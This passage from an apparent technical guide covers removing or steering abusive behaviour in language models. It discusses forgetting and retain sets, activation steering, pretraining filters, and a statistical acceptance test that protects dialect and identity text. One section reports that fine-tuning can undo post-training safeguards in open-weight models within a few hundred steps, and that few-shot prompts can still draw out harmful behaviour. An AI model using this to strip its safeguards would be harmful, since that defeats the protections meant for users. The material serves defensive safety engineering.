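The developer should keep counter-speech together with the message it answers. Hartmann and colleagues argue that any successor to Perspective should consider the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation, because these distinguish counter-speech and reclaimed slurs from attacks. The same information would help a language model learn the difference. But storing it means holding more personal data about people who may already face abuse, so the developer should keep only what is needed to understand the text.

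A closely matched retain set can undo part of the unlearning, so the developer should measure abuse again after adding it. The developer also has to keep some of each kind of text out of training to test the model on new sentences.

### Forgetting first, then restoring

Training on the forget set and a similar retain set at the same time creates a conflict between forgetting and retaining. Cheng and colleagues avoid some of this conflict by training in two stages. They use the forget set, the adjacent retain set (harmless sentences about the same group), and the remote retain set.

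The first stage raises the loss on the forget set, $L_f$, while holding the remote loss, $L_{\text{rem}}$, at its original level. It leaves out the adjacent sentences because their gradients conflict with forgetting. If $\Delta$ is the rise in the remote loss since the start, the quantity to minimise is

$$-L_f + \lambda\Delta + \frac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2.$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ starts at zero, and the algorithm adds $\mu\Delta$ to it after each step. With $\mu = 10$, if the remote loss stays 0.02 too high, the weight grows by 0.2 at every step until the loss comes back down. The developer therefore doesn't have to guess the right weight in advance.

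After this stage, the model has forgotten the target but usually does worse on the adjacent sentences. The second stage repairs this damage using the gradient of the adjacent loss, after removing any part that would change the forget loss or the remote loss. For example, if the forget gradient is $(1,0,0)$, the remote gradient is $(0,1,0)$ and the adjacent gradient is $(3,1,4)$, the update uses only $(0,0,4)$. A small step then lowers the adjacent loss by about 16 times the learning rate, compared with 26 times for the full gradient, and hardly changes the other two losses.

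This projection has a loophole, because it protects only the *average* forget loss. Suppose that two forgotten sentences each have a loss of 3. If one drops to 0.1 and the other rises to 5.9, the average is still 3, but the model has relearned the first sentence. Cheng and colleagues saw this happen. They closed the loophole by also measuring how far the whole set of losses has moved. With the $N$ losses sorted by size before ($a_i$) and after ($b_i$), the squared Wasserstein-2 distance is

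$$W_2^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i - b_i)^2.$$

In the example this is 8.4, so the change no longer looks harmless. The second stage protects $(1-\alpha)L_f + \alpha W_2^2$ instead of $L_f$ alone, and the experiments use $\alpha = 0.5$.

They also prove a limit on relearning for classifiers. Suppose a two-label classifier has a loss of at least 5 on every forgotten sentence after the first stage. If the protected quantity then moves by less than 0.01, at most 7% of those sentences can return to their old label.

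The extra protection lowers accuracy on images similar to the forgotten ones. When Cheng and colleagues removed aquarium fish from an image classifier, the version without the distance term relearned 19% of the forgotten training images, while the full version relearned none. But the term also lowered test accuracy on other fish from 87% to 78%. In a harder test with photographs of faces, the full method cut accuracy on the forgotten kind from 81% to 25%, but it also cut accuracy on similar faces from 90% to 75%.

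The ToxiGen results came from a classifier, so the method still needs to be tested on a model that writes text. It also relies on correct labels. If a harmless AAE sentence is in the forget set, the first stage targets it for removal and the second stage keeps the model from recovering it. If an insult is in the adjacent set, the second stage restores it.

### Keeping the knowledge and steering the output

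A developer may be able to make a model's output less abusive without removing what the model knows about abuse. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on C4 web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They then detoxified the models in several ways, including steering, which shifts the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model writes.

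The table gives the average Perspective score on RealToxicityPrompts, multiplied by 100, followed by the loss per token on ordinary web text.

| Treatment | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 / 2.60 | 46.1 / 2.62 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 31.0 / 2.62 | 24.8 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 / 2.63 | 20.1 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 20.4 / 2.72 | 14.3 / 2.85 |
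| Strong steering | 13.3 / 2.88 | 7.1 / 3.23 |
| Direct preference optimization | 29.7 / 2.71 | 13.0 / 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic at first but easier to detoxify. Weak steering lowered its toxicity score to 20 and raised its perplexity by only 3%. The other model needed medium steering to reach the same score, which raised its perplexity by 13%. Strong steering raised perplexity a lot for both models, by 84% for the 4chan model.

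Li and colleagues attribute this to how the model stores toxicity. In a toy model, a pattern that was rare in the training data shared its direction with other patterns, and adding examples of it separated them. Probes also detected toxicity more accurately in the model trained on the most 4chan text than in the one trained on none. If the toxicity direction overlaps less with everything else, steering along it should damage harmless text less.

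The researchers didn't test whether this holds for dialect or identity. Perspective graded all the outputs, so the scores could fail to show this kind of damage. They also chose the 10% mix because it did best in the same kind of test. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a model should know as little about abuse as possible, especially since models trained on more 4chan text were also better at recognising toxicity. Most developers can't repeat pretraining, but they can try steering the model they have before they change its weights.

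Rewriting the training text is a compromise between keeping abuse and deleting it. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that models trained on rewritten text produce much less toxic output, with little effect on other tasks. But strong rewriting can weaken tone, sarcasm and emotional intensity, and make the model's writing more uniform. Rewriting informal AAE this way could remove its style even if the basic meaning survives.

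### The case for removal

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without steering, and further training can undo changes to the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo existing protections added after pretraining within several hundred training steps or fewer.

The effects of filtering the pretraining data can last much longer. O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, and their other abilities showed no loss.

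Filtering training data seems to work less well for toxicity than for specialised knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful text. These models weren't consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones, and a few examples in the prompt could still draw out harmful behaviour. The researchers suggest that a filter can keep out specialised knowledge because it comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency to be rude needs no precise knowledge.

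Removal is most useful in open-weight models as protection against accidental abuse. It makes the model less abusive by default for people who download it and add no safeguards, though a determined user can probably still make it abusive. For a model that people can use only through the developer's service, steering or an output filter is usually the better first choice because the developer can adjust it when users report a problem.

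### The acceptance test

A developer should test the original and the changed model on the same material, none of it from the training sets, and set the limits before looking at any results. The test has seven parts:

| Part | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Matched dialect pairs | Perplexity on both versions, and accuracy on questions asked in both |
| Harmless identity sentences | Perplexity, refusals and the usefulness of answers, for each group |
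| Reclaimed slurs | Whether the model can tell friendly uses from hostile ones |
| Counter-speech | Whether it understands, continues and helps write replies to abuse |
| Abuse recognition | Share of explicit and implicit attacks it identifies, for each target group |
| Ratings by group members | Which model's replies they prefer, without knowing which is which |
| Independent grading | Abuse in the outputs, judged by people or by a classifier with other training labels |

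**Perplexity.** Suppose that perplexity rises from 30 to 36 on standard English and from 90 to 162 on AAE. The first is a rise of 1.2 times and the second of 1.8 times. The excess factor for AAE is

$$\frac{162/90}{36/30} = \frac{1.8}{1.2} = 1.5.$$

The starting gap between 30 and 90 doesn't affect this factor, and neither does the number of tokens in AAE spellings, as long as both models split text the same way. To get an interval, the developer can calculate how much more the loss per token rose on the AAE version of each pair than on the other version. If the average over 400 pairs is 0.405 with a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval is 0.307 to 0.503. Taking exponentials gives an excess factor between 1.36 and 1.65, so this model clearly exceeds a limit of 1.1.

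**Refusals.** Small samples easily miss a rise in refusals. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group of prompts needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

Detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 10% to 15% takes about 680 prompts for the original model and another 680 for the changed one. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800 for each. Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces the number needed. If 8% of prompts get a refusal only from the changed model and 3% only from the original, about 340 prompts are enough. The developer needs this many for each social group in the test.

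A model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference in refusal rates lies below the limit. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, since a test with 20 prompts would hardly ever detect a difference. If two models get the same 340 prompts and each refuses 3% that the other answers, the 95% interval runs from −2.6 to +2.6 percentage points, so the model passes with a limit of 5 points.

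Friendly and hostile uses of slurs and abusive language need separate scores. Suppose a model correctly identifies 90 of 100 friendly uses before unlearning and 60 afterwards, while its score on 100 hostile uses rises from 80 to 95. Overall accuracy falls only from 85% to 77.5%, but the model now misreads 40% of friendly uses.

If group members favour the original model in 58% of 200 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval is 51% to 65%, so its replies are probably better. Several ratings of the same reply aren't independent. Raters should also say why they preferred a reply, because a reply with less AAE may suit them just as well.

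**The grader** has to be independent of the labels the developer used for unlearning. One comparison method in *IF-GUIDE* (2025) removes training text that Detoxify scores above 0.25, and Detoxify then grades the resulting model. The paper describes this as the best case for filtering, but the same setup in an acceptance test would hide the classifier's mistakes.

A language model isn't necessarily a neutral replacement. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's study, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged religious advice about modesty and neutral debate about gender roles as sexist more often than the annotators did. Giving it the annotators' definition reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them. The smaller classifiers trained for the study made the opposite mistake, missing implicit sexism, but their overall scores were fairly close to the language model's. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible,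 or calibrated open-weight classifiers alongside them. They also recommend fully disclosing the settings and prompt of any language model used as a judge.

### Common failures

The results often suggest what went wrong:

| What the results show | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier reports much less abuse, but human readers see little change | The grader shares labels with the forget set | Use a different grader and reread the outputs |
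| Slurs disappear, but polite insults remain | The forget set contains mostly explicit abuse | Add implicit attacks that group members have checked |
| Perplexity rises much more on AAE than on standard English | AAE in the forget set, or too little in the retain set | Relabel, then add harmless AAE |
| The model does well on retained AAE but badly on new AAE | It has memorised the retained sentences | Use more varied text |
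| Refusals stay level, but answers about one group get vaguer | Damage that refusal counts miss | Have group members compare answers, and add good ones to the retain set |
| Less abusive output, but worse recognition of abuse | The method erased knowledge of abuse | Steer the output instead |
| A high average loss on the forget set, but near-zero loss on some texts | Uneven forgetting | Check the whole distribution of losses |
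| Abuse returns after brief retraining | The method suppressed the behaviour without removing it | Don't claim removal, especially for open weights |

Some failed tests will be false alarms. If a developer tests 13 groups separately at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance that at least one group appears to have changed is about 49% if the tests are independent. The developer should repeat a failed test with new sentences before changing the model. The developer should also test with new sentences after every repair, because a model adjusted until it passes one fixed test may have improved only on that test.
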